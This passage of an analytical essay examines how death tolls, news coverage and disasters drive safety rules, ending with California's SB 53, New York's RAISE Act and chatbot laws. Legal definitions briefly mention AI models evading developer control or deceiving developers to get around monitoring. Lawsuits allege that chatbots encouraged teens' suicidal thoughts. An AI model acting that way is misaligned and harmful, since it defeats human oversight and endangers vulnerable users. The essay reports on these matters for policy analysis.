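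Party loyalty may also start to matter for a technology that was not a party issue at first. The House was almost unanimous about coal mine safety in 1969 but closely divided in 2010, after Upper Big Branch. A disaster may have much more effect if it happens before the parties divide over an industry than if it happens a few decades later.

Kahn also suggests that new regulation is least likely after a disaster when there are few polluters to regulate, or when the threat of fines or public disapproval can make existing companies behave better. If he is right about the first condition, a technology that a handful of firms control would get fewer new rules after an accident than one with thousands of suppliers. But he based this on only five disasters, and Three Mile Island fits the first condition poorly, since American regulators imposed extensive new requirements on the few companies that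 ran reactors.

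## News coverage and experiments on how people weigh numbers of deaths

Disasters seem to affect which problems a legislature takes up more than how its members vote. Legislators and voters learn of most disasters from the news, so editors strongly influence which deaths can lead a legislature to take up a problem.

### Disasters during the Olympics

It is hard to show that news coverage changes what governments do, because a severe disaster gets more coverage and more help even if officials ignore the news. *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) addresses this problem by considering what else was in the news at the time. It covers about 5,000 natural disasters outside the United States between 1968 and 2002. The American ambassador usually decided whether to make an official disaster declaration, which released relief money. About one in ten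 of the disasters appeared on the main American networks' evening news, and about one in five received relief.

Two storms in India illustrate how news coverage can affect disaster relief. One killed 250 people in 1998. American networks covered it, and two days later the American ambassador declared a disaster. The other killed 278 people in May 1999, on the day a student shot six classmates at a high school near Atlanta. The networks covered the shooting but not the storm, and the storm's victims got no American relief.

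Eisensee and Strömberg used the Olympic Games to test whether news coverage affects disaster relief, because the Games fill the evening news but have no effect on floods or earthquakes. Disasters during the Games were about as severe as others, but they were roughly 5 percentage points less likely to be on the news and 6 points less likely to receive relief. A disaster during the Games had to kill about three times as many people to have the same chance of relief as one on an ordinary day.

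Eisensee and Strömberg also measured how much time the networks gave to their top three stories. On the day of the verdict in O. J. Simpson's murder trial, those stories took up sixteen and a half minutes of a half-hour broadcast. Disasters got less coverage and less relief when the top stories took more time. Big stories might distract officials as well as journalists, but the Olympic result held when the researchers left out the four Summer Games that had caused political disputes.

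Coverage mattered most for disasters of moderate importance. An enormous earthquake would get relief without coverage, and most small floods would get none even with it. For disasters that the networks reported only when little else was happening, coverage raised the chance of relief by around 70 percentage points, with a wide margin of error. The average effect across all disasters was probably no more than 16 points. Safety laws probably respond less to coverage than relief does, because relief is easier to grant. Until 2002, a disaster declaration let the embassy spend up to $25,000 immediately, with no vote in Congress and no industry lobbying against it.

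### Deaths needed for equal coverage

Eisensee and Strömberg then estimated how many people each type of disaster had to kill to have the same chance of appearing on the news. They allowed for the number of people affected, the country, the year and the month.

| Type of disaster | Share on the news | Deaths needed to match one death in a volcanic eruption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Volcano | 30% | 1 |
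| Earthquake | 33% | 2 |
| Fire | 14% | 12 |
| Storm | 14% | 280 |
| Flood | 9% | 674 |
| Landslide | 7% | 882 |
| Epidemic | 2% | 1,696 |
| Drought | 4% | 2,395 |
| Cold wave | 6% | 3,150 |
| Food shortage | 3% | 38,920 |

A disaster in South or Central America needed 3 times as many deaths as a similar one in Europe to get the same news coverage. The figure was 43 times for Asia, 45 times for Africa and 91 times for the Pacific.

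The larger ratios look more exact than they are. They come from this formula:

ratio of deaths = *e*<sup>gap ÷ 0.0605</sup>

The gap is the difference in the chance of coverage between two types of disaster that kill the same number of people. The 0.0605 is how much that chance rises when the number of deaths is multiplied by *e*, about 2.7. Between volcanoes and food shortages the gap is 0.64, which gives a ratio of about 39,000. A small error in the gap changes the ratio enormously. The data include only 38 food shortages, and the networks covered about one of them. Allowing only for the standard error of that estimate, a food shortage might need anywhere from about 700 to more than 400,000 times as many deaths as an earthquake. (The paper's introduction gives the figure of 40,000 for droughts, but its own table gives 2,395 for those.)

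The general order is more believable, because earthquakes and eruptions start at a known time and produce dramatic pictures. Droughts, famines and most of the harm from pollution develop over months.

*Social and Genetic Ties Drive Skewed Cross-Border Media Coverage of Disasters* (Fetzer and Garg, 2025), a much larger study, found a similar order. It used 135 million articles from 466 news sources in 123 countries to measure how much more often each country's media mentioned another country in the three days after a disaster there. On average, mentions rose 7.4 percent after an earthquake, 2.9 percent after a technological disaster such as a transport accident, 2.1 percent after a wildfire and 1.3 percent after a storm. There was no clear rise after floods, droughts or extreme temperatures.

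The journal *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026. The press releases give different counts of the disasters studied. University of Warwick's *Research finds that global media distorts coverage of climate disasters* (2026) gives 3,769, as the preprint did, while University of Bonn's *Droughts and Floods Attract Little Media Attention* (2026) gives just over 2,600.

Coverage rose with the number of deaths, with a sharp increase once a disaster had killed more than about 20 people. Fetzer and Garg think editors may use a rough threshold when they choose foreign stories. Still, the type of disaster, its length and its death toll together explained only about 12 percent of the variation in coverage. Adding measures of how closely two countries were connected raised this to about 19 percent.

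Personal connections, which the researchers measured partly by Facebook friendships, mattered most. Their model predicts that German media would give a storm that killed 100 people in Bangladesh about as much extra coverage as one that killed 43 in Italy. Indian media would give the same extra coverage to a storm that killed 45 people in Bangladesh as to one that killed 100 in Italy. Trade made little difference in this study. But the University of Zurich describes another 2026 study in which a country's wealth and trade affected coverage of its climate disasters more than the number of disasters did. The two findings may be compatible, since Fetzer and Garg measured the increase in coverage after a disaster rather than total coverage.

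The studies by Eisensee and Strömberg and by Fetzer and Garg provide little evidence about dispersed deaths. Both took their disasters from the same database, which includes an event only if it killed at least ten people, affected at least a hundred, or led to a state of emergency or an international appeal.

### Plane crashes, road deaths and heart disease

Dispersed deaths get very little news coverage relative to their number. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared how many people 15 causes of death killed in the United States in 2023 with how often the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News mentioned each cause. Heart disease and cancer caused 56 percent of the deaths but got 7 percent of the coverage. Homicide and terrorism got more than half of the coverage, although homicide caused less than 1 percent of the deaths and terrorism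 killed 16 people. Coverage was much the same across the three outlets, although their politics differ a good deal.

Accidents were an exception. They caused 7.8 percent of the deaths and got 9.7 percent of the mentions in the *New York Times*. The category ranges from falls at home to plane crashes, so these figures do not show which accidents got the attention.

Cobb and Primo (2003), in *The Plane Truth*, examined American airline crashes in the 1990s and the reactions to them. The book's first chapter, published online by Brookings as *Plane Crashes and Public Policy* (2016), opens with the week in July 1996 when TWA flight 800 exploded after taking off from New York, killing 230 people. The crash became the year's biggest news story. That same week, 842 people died on American roads, and the national media covered none of those accidents. The chapter also cites aviation expert Arnold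 Barnett's calculation that the *New York Times* gave plane crashes about 8,000 times as much coverage per death as cancer in 1988 and 1989.

A crash in the United States gets more American coverage than one abroad. Cobb and Primo expect a story to last longer if a prominent person may be to blame, or if the cause is a mystery, because that gives reporters something to follow. Deliberate attacks attract the most attention. Hijackings, bombings and military attacks made up about 7 percent of 486 fatal airline events between 1978 and 1994 but accounted for half of the *New York Times* articles on those events.

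Between 1991 and 2015, Dutch newspapers wrote more about plane crashes even as the number of aviation incidents fell, PsyPost reports. This may be because a crash is bigger news when crashes are rare.

Public attention also seems to depend on the number of deaths only above a threshold. *Dynamics and Biases of Online Attention* (García-Gavilanes, Tsvetkova and Yasseri, 2016) counted visits to new Wikipedia articles about air accidents. In the English edition, the number of deaths made no difference to visits on an article's busiest day when fewer than about 40 people died. Above 40, visits rose steeply, perhaps almost as fast as the square of the number of deaths. The Spanish edition had a less obvious threshold at about 70. Both thresholds are approximate because the researchers picked them by looking at a graph, and only 38 accidents in the English data were above 40. For the same number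 of deaths, a North American airline's accident also drew about 47 times as much attention from English-language readers as an African airline's.

Interest faded within about a week, however many people had died. If news coverage fades the same way, a deadlier disaster gets more attention, but legislators have no more time to use it.

Despite heavy coverage of flight 800, regulators took years to address the cause of the crash. As with the treaties that followed Chernobyl, the least burdensome rule came first. Within three months of the crash, Congress passed a law on how airlines must treat the families of crash victims. Investigators found that vapour in a nearly empty fuel tank had exploded. In 2001 the FAA ordered work to prevent sparks in fuel tanks, but it did not require airlines to make the vapour itself less flammable until 2008, twelve years after the crash.

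### Why concern grows more slowly than the numbers

People notice one extra candle more easily in a dark room than in a bright one. In 1997 the psychologists David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and two colleagues tested whether people similarly place less value on saving a given number of lives when more lives are at risk. In one experiment, participants judged a plan to save 4,500 lives in a Rwandan refugee camp by providing clean water. They valued the plan more when the camp held 11,000 people than when it held 250,000.

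In another experiment, participants said how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when a disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. Participants who valued every life equally would have given the same answer in both cases. If they had cared only about the share of people saved, the second answer would have been 174,000. The actual answer lies between 9,000 and 174,000, so people may seem less concerned about large numbers partly because they prefer to solve most of a problem.

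The researchers called this weakening concern *psychophysical numbing*. Slovic later argued that it helps explain why governments do so little about genocide. In a 2007 essay, he suggested that concern may even fall as the number of victims grows.

Christopher Olivola and Namika Sagara argued in 2009 that people have no fixed scale for death tolls and compare each new one with others they remember. On this account, concern levels off as tolls rise because small tolls are much more common than large ones. Suppose someone remembers ten events that killed 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 10, 30, 150 and 2,000 people. A new toll of 4 is higher than five of them, 40 is higher than eight, and 400 is higher than nine. Going from 4 to 40 therefore moves the event up three places, but going from 40 to 400 moves it up only one.

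If this is right, changing the death tolls people have seen should change how they react to new ones. Olivola and Sagara tested this by asking people to choose between a fixed number of deaths and a gamble with the same average. Someone who feels that 200 deaths are much less than twice as bad as 100 should prefer an even chance of 200 deaths or none to 100 deaths for sure. Showing people different sets of death tolls first changed their choices. People in India and Indonesia, where disasters kill large numbers more often, were also less inclined to gamble than people in the United States and Japan. Those countries differ in many other ways, so the first result is more convincing.

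This could be one reason the Sago mine explosion led to a law so quickly. Twelve deaths would hardly have stood out in 1907, but by 2006 far fewer American coal miners were dying in accidents.

### One accident that kills 100, or 100 that kill one

Psychologists often describe numbing with a power function, in which concern equals the number of deaths raised to some power below one. If that power is one half, concern is the square root of the event toll:

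- one accident that kills 100 people: √100 = 10
- 100 accidents that kill one person each: 100 × √1 = 100

Numbing alone therefore predicts ten times as much concern about the dispersed deaths, but dispersed deaths usually get less concern than deaths in a single event. Luca and colleagues, for example, estimated that one death in a mass shooting affects the number of gun bills as much as about 125 ordinary gun homicides.

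The calculation assumes that people hear about every death. The next table shows what happens if accidents below a certain size get no coverage and so cause no public concern. It uses minimums of 20 and 40 deaths, roughly the thresholds found by Fetzer and Garg and by García-Gavilanes and colleagues.

| How 100 people die | Concern with no minimum | Minimum of 20 deaths | Minimum of 40 deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
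| One accident kills 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Two accidents kill 50 each | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Four accidents kill 25 each | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Ten accidents kill 10 each | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 accidents kill one each | 100 | 0 | 0 |

With either minimum, the single large accident causes more concern than the 100 separate deaths. This holds even if the cut-off is not strict and journalists cover some single deaths, as long as they cover fewer than one in ten. In July 1996, flight 800 would have scored about 15. The road deaths could have scored as much as 842 if each had received separate attention, but without national coverage they would have scored zero.

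If accidents must reach a minimum size to make the news, several accidents that each just reach it cause the most concern. This agrees with O'Donovan's finding that policy windows tend to open after repeated experience of a problem. Eisensee and Strömberg found a similar pattern in news coverage: networks were about 7 percentage points more likely to cover a disaster if they had covered one of the same type on another continent in the previous three days.

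A minimum would also help explain how scattered deaths occasionally lead to fast rules. Once investigators had traced the Firestone tyre deaths to the same products, reporters could treat the deaths as one story. The newspaper campaign in Victoria similarly combined a year of separate road deaths into one figure, 1,034.

The usual pattern could also arise without a coverage threshold, because attention to large crashes may grow faster than the number of deaths, as the Wikipedia figures suggest. If attention grew with the square of the number of deaths, one accident that killed 100 people would score 10,000, while 100 separate deaths would score 100 in total. But visits to a web page measure curiosity, whereas in the numbing experiments people judged what lives were worth.

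### Victims with names

People tend to help a particular person more readily than a statistical group, which psychologists call the *identified-victim effect*. In 2007 Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic paid participants $5 to complete a survey and invited them to donate some of it to Save the Children. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about hunger affecting millions of people gave $1.14. Those who read both gave $1.43.

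The effect is probably much weaker than this experiment suggests. In 2016 Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined the results of 41 studies and found an average correlation of 0.05, which means that identifying a victim explains about 0.25 percent of the variation in how much people help. The effect was clearest when people were shown a photograph of one poor child.

In 2023 Maximilian Maier and two colleagues repeated the Rokia experiment with about 1,000 people and found no effect. Their participants made hypothetical donations, unlike those in the original experiment. But when Maier and his colleagues reanalysed the 41 earlier studies, they also found signs that researchers had been more likely to publish positive results. They suggested that people may take little notice of the number of victims.

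Legislators evidently believe that naming a bill after a victim helps it pass. New Jersey passed Megan's Law, on notifying communities about sex offenders, about three months after a man murdered seven-year-old Megan Kanka in 1994. But a list of such laws leaves out named victims whose deaths led to no law. In Britain, a bill to create a right to clean air, which its supporters called Ella's Law after Ella Adoo-Kissi-Debrah, passed the House of Lords in 2022 but ran out of time in the Commons.

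### Accidents that nearly happened

A near miss can warn people about a danger without killing anyone, but it can also reassure them. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied this in 2008, partly because of the space shuttle *Columbia*, which broke up in 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. Foam had come loose on most earlier launches for which NASA had good pictures, and because those shuttles had returned safely, managers came to see foam loss as a maintenance problem.

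In one of their experiments, participants judged a manager whose spacecraft mission had succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by luck. They rated the lucky manager nearly as highly as the successful one, although the manager had made the same decisions in all three cases. In another, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through bad weather. Those who knew that earlier drives in similar weather had ended safely were more willing to take the risk, even though everyone had the same figures for the chance of damage.

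When people do not know the odds, a safe outcome gives them some reason for confidence, but usually not much. If a storm wrecks the rover one time in four, three safe drives in a row still happen 42 percent of the time.

Later experiments by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, published in 2012, found that a near miss can make people more cautious if they see it as a disaster that almost happened rather than one that did not happen. People were less interested in insurance after a hurricane left a house undamaged, for example, but a reminder of how close the damage had come could reverse this. Three Mile Island looked like a disaster that had almost happened, because it was soon clear that the accident had badly damaged the reactor's core.

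### Accidents with the same death toll

A power function gives every accident that kills nobody a score of zero, so it cannot explain why one near miss leads to new rules and another makes people more relaxed. Any formula based only on the number of deaths has the same problem, because it treats two accidents with the same toll as equally serious.

In 1984, Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff criticised formulas that raised the number of deaths to a power above one, for instance by squaring it. Some analysts wanted to use these formulas because they thought the public was especially afraid of large accidents. The numbing experiments later pointed to a power below one. To measure signal value, the three psychologists had asked people in a small survey how much they would learn about future risks from various imaginary accidents. A partial reactor meltdown that killed one person ranked above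 a runway collision that killed 600 and a meteorite that killed 4,000 people in a stadium.

Slovic and his colleagues recommended giving up such formulas and working out in detail the consequences of an accident, including plant closures, lawsuits and stricter rules. That requires predicting how the public and the government will react, which the formulas were supposed to make unnecessary.

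## Laws and official standards that name a number of deaths

Several governments have written fixed numbers of deaths, or formulas based on the number of deaths, into their rules, despite the objections of Slovic and his colleagues. Governments use them to decide who investigates an accident, what people may build near a chemical plant, or which events a company has to plan for and report, but none of them obliges a legislature to pass a law.

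### Accident grades in China

The Chinese State Council's *Regulations on the Reporting, Investigation and Handling of Work Safety Accidents* (2007) sort workplace accidents into four grades. Deaths, serious injuries or financial losses alone can raise an accident's grade, and the grade determines which level of government investigates.

| Deaths | Or serious injuries | Or direct losses, in yuan | Who investigates |
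| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 or more | 100 or more | 100 million or more | The State Council, or a department it authorises |
| 10 to 29 | 50 to 99 | 50 million to 100 million | The province |
| 3 to 9 | 10 to 49 | 10 million to 50 million | The city |
| Fewer than 3 | Fewer than 10 | Less than 10 million | The county |

On May 22, 2026, a gas explosion at the Liushenyu coal mine in Shanxi province killed at least 82 people. By the next day a State Council team had promised a rigorous investigation, according to Xinhua's *State Council vows to thoroughly, uncompromisingly probe coal mine explosion* (2026). Smaller accidents do not get this treatment, however many there are. Jiang (2026), in *China reports significant drop in workplace accidents, deaths in Q1*, gives 3,122 people dead or missing in 3,258 accidents between January and March, none of them in the top grade. That is about 35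 people a day, which would be enough to bring in the State Council every day if they all died in one place. (American officials have a simpler line for mines, where an accident that kills five or more people is a "disaster", but this is mainly a category for statistics.)

The grades also give local officials a reason to report fewer deaths. In May 2009 a bridge collapsed during demolition in Zhuzhou, in Hunan province. The government reported nine deaths, but two funeral homes told journalists that they had received 11 bodies, according to the South China Morning Post's *Watchdog issues guidelines, penalties for work accidents*. Under the 2007 regulations, a tenth death would have moved the investigation from the city to the province. Chinese news media suggested that a toll below ten could have spared officials an investigation that might have uncovered corruption.

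### Death ceilings

China also set limits on yearly totals. In 2004 the State Council decided that accidental deaths should fall by 2.5 percent a year, and each province received "death ceilings" for different kinds of accident. The New York Times' *Grading Teachers by the Test* reports that 20 of the 31 provinces eventually adopted a "no safety, no promotion" policy for officials who exceeded them. By 2012 recorded deaths had almost halved, although meeting the target exactly for eight years would have cut them by only 18 percent.

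Some of that improvement came from misreported deaths. In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang (2017) compared the deaths each province reported with its ceilings. Officials cannot control accidents precisely, so if deaths were counted honestly, about as many provinces should finish the year slightly above a ceiling as slightly below it. Fisman and Wang found many reports just below the ceiling and very few just above. Real safety measures seem unlikely to produce such a sharp break in every category of accident, though a province close to its limit in November might have kept its count down by closing its most dangerous mines for the rest of the year.

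Recorded deaths fell further in provinces that also gave city officials safety incentives. The larger drop could reflect safer workplaces, better concealment or both. The ceilings may have reduced the running toll, but they certainly made the known toll less reliable.

### How often a large accident may happen

A planner who has to decide whether to allow houses near a chemical plant needs an estimate of deaths that have not happened. Engineers calculate how many people each possible accident would kill and how often it is likely to occur. They plot the results as an *F-N curve*, in which *F* is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill *N* or more people. A government can then draw a line that the curve should stay below:

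*F*(*N*) ≤ *C* ÷ *N*<sup>a</sup>

*C* sets how strict the line is overall, and *a* sets how quickly it tightens as accidents get larger. The Netherlands used *C* = 0.001 and *a* = 2, starting at ten deaths:

- 10 or more deaths: 0.001 ÷ 10² = 0.00001, or once in 100,000 years
- 100 or more deaths: 0.001 ÷ 100² = 0.0000001, or once in 10 million years

An accident that kills ten times as many people must therefore be a hundred times rarer. The next table compares the Dutch line with one where *a* is 1 and *C* is 0.0001, so the two lines meet at ten deaths. Each row assumes a site where only one kind of accident can happen, and it happens as often as the line allows.

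| Deaths per accident | Accidents per million years, *a* = 1 | Total deaths, *a* = 1 | Accidents per million years, *a* = 2 | Total deaths, *a* = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.001 | 1 |

When *a* is 1, the permitted number of deaths is the same however they are grouped. When *a* is 2, a site is allowed 100 deaths per million years if people die ten at a time, but only 10 if they die a hundred at a time. Under the Dutch line, one accident that kills 100 people in effect counts the same as 100 accidents that kill ten each, although the 100 smaller accidents would kill 1,000 people. Risk analysts call this *aversion* to large accidents, and it occurs whenever *a* is above 1.

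The Dutch government put the line into a decree in 2004, four years after a fireworks depot exploded in Enschede and killed 23 people. The line was a guide value, so a local authority could approve a plan that exceeded it if the authority gave reasons. In 2024, a new planning law replaced the line with zones around hazardous sites where authorities must consider extra protection.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, chose a single point instead of a line. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), it proposed to treat the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 per year. It based this on earlier decisions about a cluster of oil and gas sites at Canvey Island, on the Thames. The Dutch limit for such an accident is 500 times lower, at one in 2.5 million per year, but a company that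 meets the British limit must still reduce the risk further wherever that is reasonably practicable. When British analysts extended the criterion to other sizes of accident, they usually set *a* at 1, which involves no aversion.

The main objection to aversion to large accidents is that it can lead to more deaths. Suppose a regulator has enough money to prevent either twenty accidents that kill one person each or one accident that kills ten. If it squares the number of deaths in each accident, the small accidents score 20 in total and the large one scores 100. It therefore prevents the large one, and ten more people die than if it had prevented the small ones.

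Defenders rightly reply that a large accident can do extra damage by overwhelming hospitals, breaking up a community or shutting down an industry, but the number of deaths is a poor measure of that damage, as Three Mile Island showed. It is also unclear whether the public wants large accidents to get extra weight. In 1995 the economists Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes published a survey of views on safety in the London Underground. Respondents wanted to spend more per life saved there than on the roads, mostly because passengers have so little control, and hardly at all because many might die at once.

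In 1997, Andrew Evans and Neville Verlander pointed out that a site fails if its curve crosses the line at any point, even if it is much safer than another site at every other point, which can lead to inconsistent decisions. The curves are also only as accurate as the estimates behind them, and nobody can check by observation that something happens once in 10 million years.

### Fifty deaths in American AI laws

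California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that one of the most powerful AI models will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). To count, the risk must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

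This number applies even if nobody has died, because it defines which risks companies must prepare for. A developer of such models with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. It must also summarise its assessments when it releases a model. Gluck points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that neither state explicitly requires any specific test.

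Britain's regulator and California's legislature both chose 50, but only the British criterion includes a frequency, once in 5,000 years. California's SB 53 leaves each developer to set its own thresholds for when a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk.

The number in the bill was originally higher, at more than 100 people in July 2025, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Halving it may not have made the law broader, because the July version also covered harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct", while the final law covers only a single incident. If someone used a model to prepare ten linked gas attacks that killed 11 people each, the July version would probably have counted all 110 deaths together, but a court applying the final law might see ten separate incidents, each far below the threshold. In September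 the committee listed several ways in which lawmakers had narrowed the bill to satisfy opponents, including removing independent audits.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, originally set the threshold at the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. It also banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced that threshold with California's definition and dropped the ban. The governor signed it on March 27, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

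| | RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | RAISE Act as amended in 2026 | SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People killed or seriously injured | 100 or more | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Ban on deploying models with an unreasonable risk of this harm | Yes | No | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation |

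A lower number of deaths looks like a stricter law, but New York weakened its law in the same amendment that lowered the number.

Both states set a much lower threshold for reporting incidents that have already happened. A developer must report any "critical safety incident", which includes a single death or injury resulting from loss of control over a model or from theft of, or tampering with, its weights (the numerical values that determine how it behaves). A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring, if this clearly increases the risk of a catastrophe, even if nobody is harmed. An imminent risk of death or serious injury shortens the reporting deadline to 24 hours.

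California exempts these reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised summaries. If officials learn of an incident before the public does, it is less likely to become a focusing event in Birkland's sense, unless journalists discover it on their own.

### One death in Europe, and criteria without a number

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents" involving high-risk systems, and a single death qualifies. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes the definition, which also includes serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. An incident counts even if the system led to the harm only indirectly. Companies have ten days to report a death, two days to report disruption of infrastructure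 and 15 days to report most other incidents.

The European rule applies to a death that has occurred, while California's figure of 50 applies to a possible future accident, so the two numbers are not directly comparable. The European rule is closer to California's definition of a critical safety incident, for which one death can also be enough. The two differ in which causes of death they cover. If a medical AI system recommended the wrong dose and killed a patient, the death would fit the European definition. It would probably not count in California unless someone had lost control of one of the most powerful models, though the state has a separate law on companion chatbots.

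*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, and none of them is a fixed number of deaths. Some events, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control, would qualify immediately, even if nobody had been hurt. This is based on the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report any case of smallpox. Most other incidents would have to be severe and spread across borders.

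Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten incidents. Five qualified for an international response, two for a lower-level alert and three for neither. One of the five was the psychological harm that some people suffer from talking to chatbots. OpenAI had reported that around 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed possible signs of conditions such as psychosis or mania. No single conversation would have met the criteria, so the researchers grouped cases with a common cause and assessed them together, as European rules on computer failures at banks already require.

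The result for chatbots is less solid than it looks. An incident was supposed to reach the fourth of five severity levels, but Gomez and colleagues report that the chatbot incident did not reach it in any single category of harm, so they evidently relied on their own judgement. They argue more convincingly that SB 53 is weak because its focus on single incidents of more than 50 casualties leaves out harm that builds up gradually.

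One proposal for ongoing harm is to establish a normal rate and require a report when the rate rises unusually. Logan's count of deaths in the London fog worked much like this. Such a system would need continuous data, which only the developers now have, and they have the least incentive to report a problem. Chinese officials were in a similar position when they counted deaths against their own ceilings.

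Sidhu and colleagues raise the more basic question of where one incident ends and the next begins. This is hard to decide for software because many copies of a model can fail in the same way. If operators lost control of a model and it killed one patient in each of 60 hospitals, this could count as one incident with 60 deaths, above California's threshold, or as 60 incidents with one death each.

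## What governments have done after AI incidents and deaths linked to AI

Most of the deaths people have blamed on AI involved chatbots and happened one at a time, in different places. No single incident came near the 50-death threshold in California's SB 53. California and New York still each passed two laws on companion chatbots between May 2025 and October 2026, while Congress passed none.

### Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

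Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, whose app lets users talk to fictional characters. She alleged that her son had become emotionally dependent on one of its chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge let the case go ahead. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle in January 2026. They did not disclose the terms.

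Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents found his conversations with ChatGPT on his phone and sued OpenAI on August 26. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, told him about methods and discouraged him from confiding in them. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times, that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that he had broken the company's terms of use.

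Both sides agree that Raine discussed suicide with ChatGPT, but they disagree about whether he would have lived without it. No court has decided, and the Setzer settlement also left the question of cause open. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated the case brought by Raine's parents with 12 others, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By December there were 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

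Individual cases cannot show how many deaths chatbots have caused. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If 100 million Americans used a chatbot that had no effect on suicide, about 14,000 of them would still die by suicide each year, and some would have told the chatbot about their plans. But the known toll may also be too low, because many families never look at the conversations. A 13-year-old girl in Colorado died three months before Setzer, after long exchanges with Character.AI's chatbots, and the public learned of her death only when her parents sued in September 2025.

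### Two laws in New York and two in California

The lags in the table are measured from each boy's death, with the lag from the lawsuit in brackets. The death counts are rough totals from lawsuits and press reports. They leave out murders in which the killer had asked a chatbot for information. Including them would nearly double the last two figures.

| Law | Signed | Deaths publicly linked to chatbots by then | Months since Setzer's death (lawsuit) | Months since Raine's death (lawsuit) |
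| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York's first companion law | May 2025 | 2 | 14 (7) | 1 (before the lawsuit) |
| California's SB 243 | October 13, 2025 | About 9 | 19 (12) | 6 (2) |
| California's Adam's Law | September 10, 2026 | About 20 | 30 (23) | 17 (12) |
| New York's second law | October 28, 2026 | Just over 20 | 32 (24) | 19 (14) |

New York put its first law into the state budget. The law required companies to look for signs of suicidal thoughts, refer users to a crisis service, and remind them every three hours that they were not talking to a person, according to WSHU (2025). When it passed, nobody had publicly connected Raine's death with ChatGPT.

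California's SB 243 also predates Raine's death, since senators introduced it three months earlier, in January 2025. Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots* describes how his death and leaked documents about Meta's chatbots later brought the bill more attention. Its requirements follow New York's fairly closely, as JD Supra's *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* points out. The lag of under two months between the Raine lawsuit and the law's enactment therefore shows how quickly a legislature can act when a bill is already drafted.

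On the day Governor Newsom signed SB 243, he vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or sexual conversations. Raine's parents had wanted AB 1064, Wolffe reported in *Following teen suicides, companion chatbots will need to refer CA users*. Meta and a trade association had opposed it, according to ArcaMax. Newsom said the bill might amount to a complete ban for minors. OpenAI, which had just announced new parental controls, praised him for signing SB 243.

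Eleven months later, the governor signed a bill containing much of what the parents had asked for. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that a company must either find out each user's age or treat everyone as a child. If it allows children, it must assess the risks before releasing a chatbot, submit to independent audits, and switch off features such as long-term memory by default. *A Victory for Children*, a press release from the office of Senator Steve Padilla, who co-wrote the bill, adds that families can sue over some violations. The bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4. Most of its requirements take effect in July 2027, more than two years after Raine died.

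OpenAI changed its position between the two California laws. In 2025 it argued that the federal government should set the rules, and its president gave tens of millions of dollars to a political committee that opposed state AI laws. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI staff negotiated Adam's Law with the bill's authors a year later and that the company then endorsed it. Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic also took part. Anthropic avoided most of the law's duties because it does not allow users under 18.

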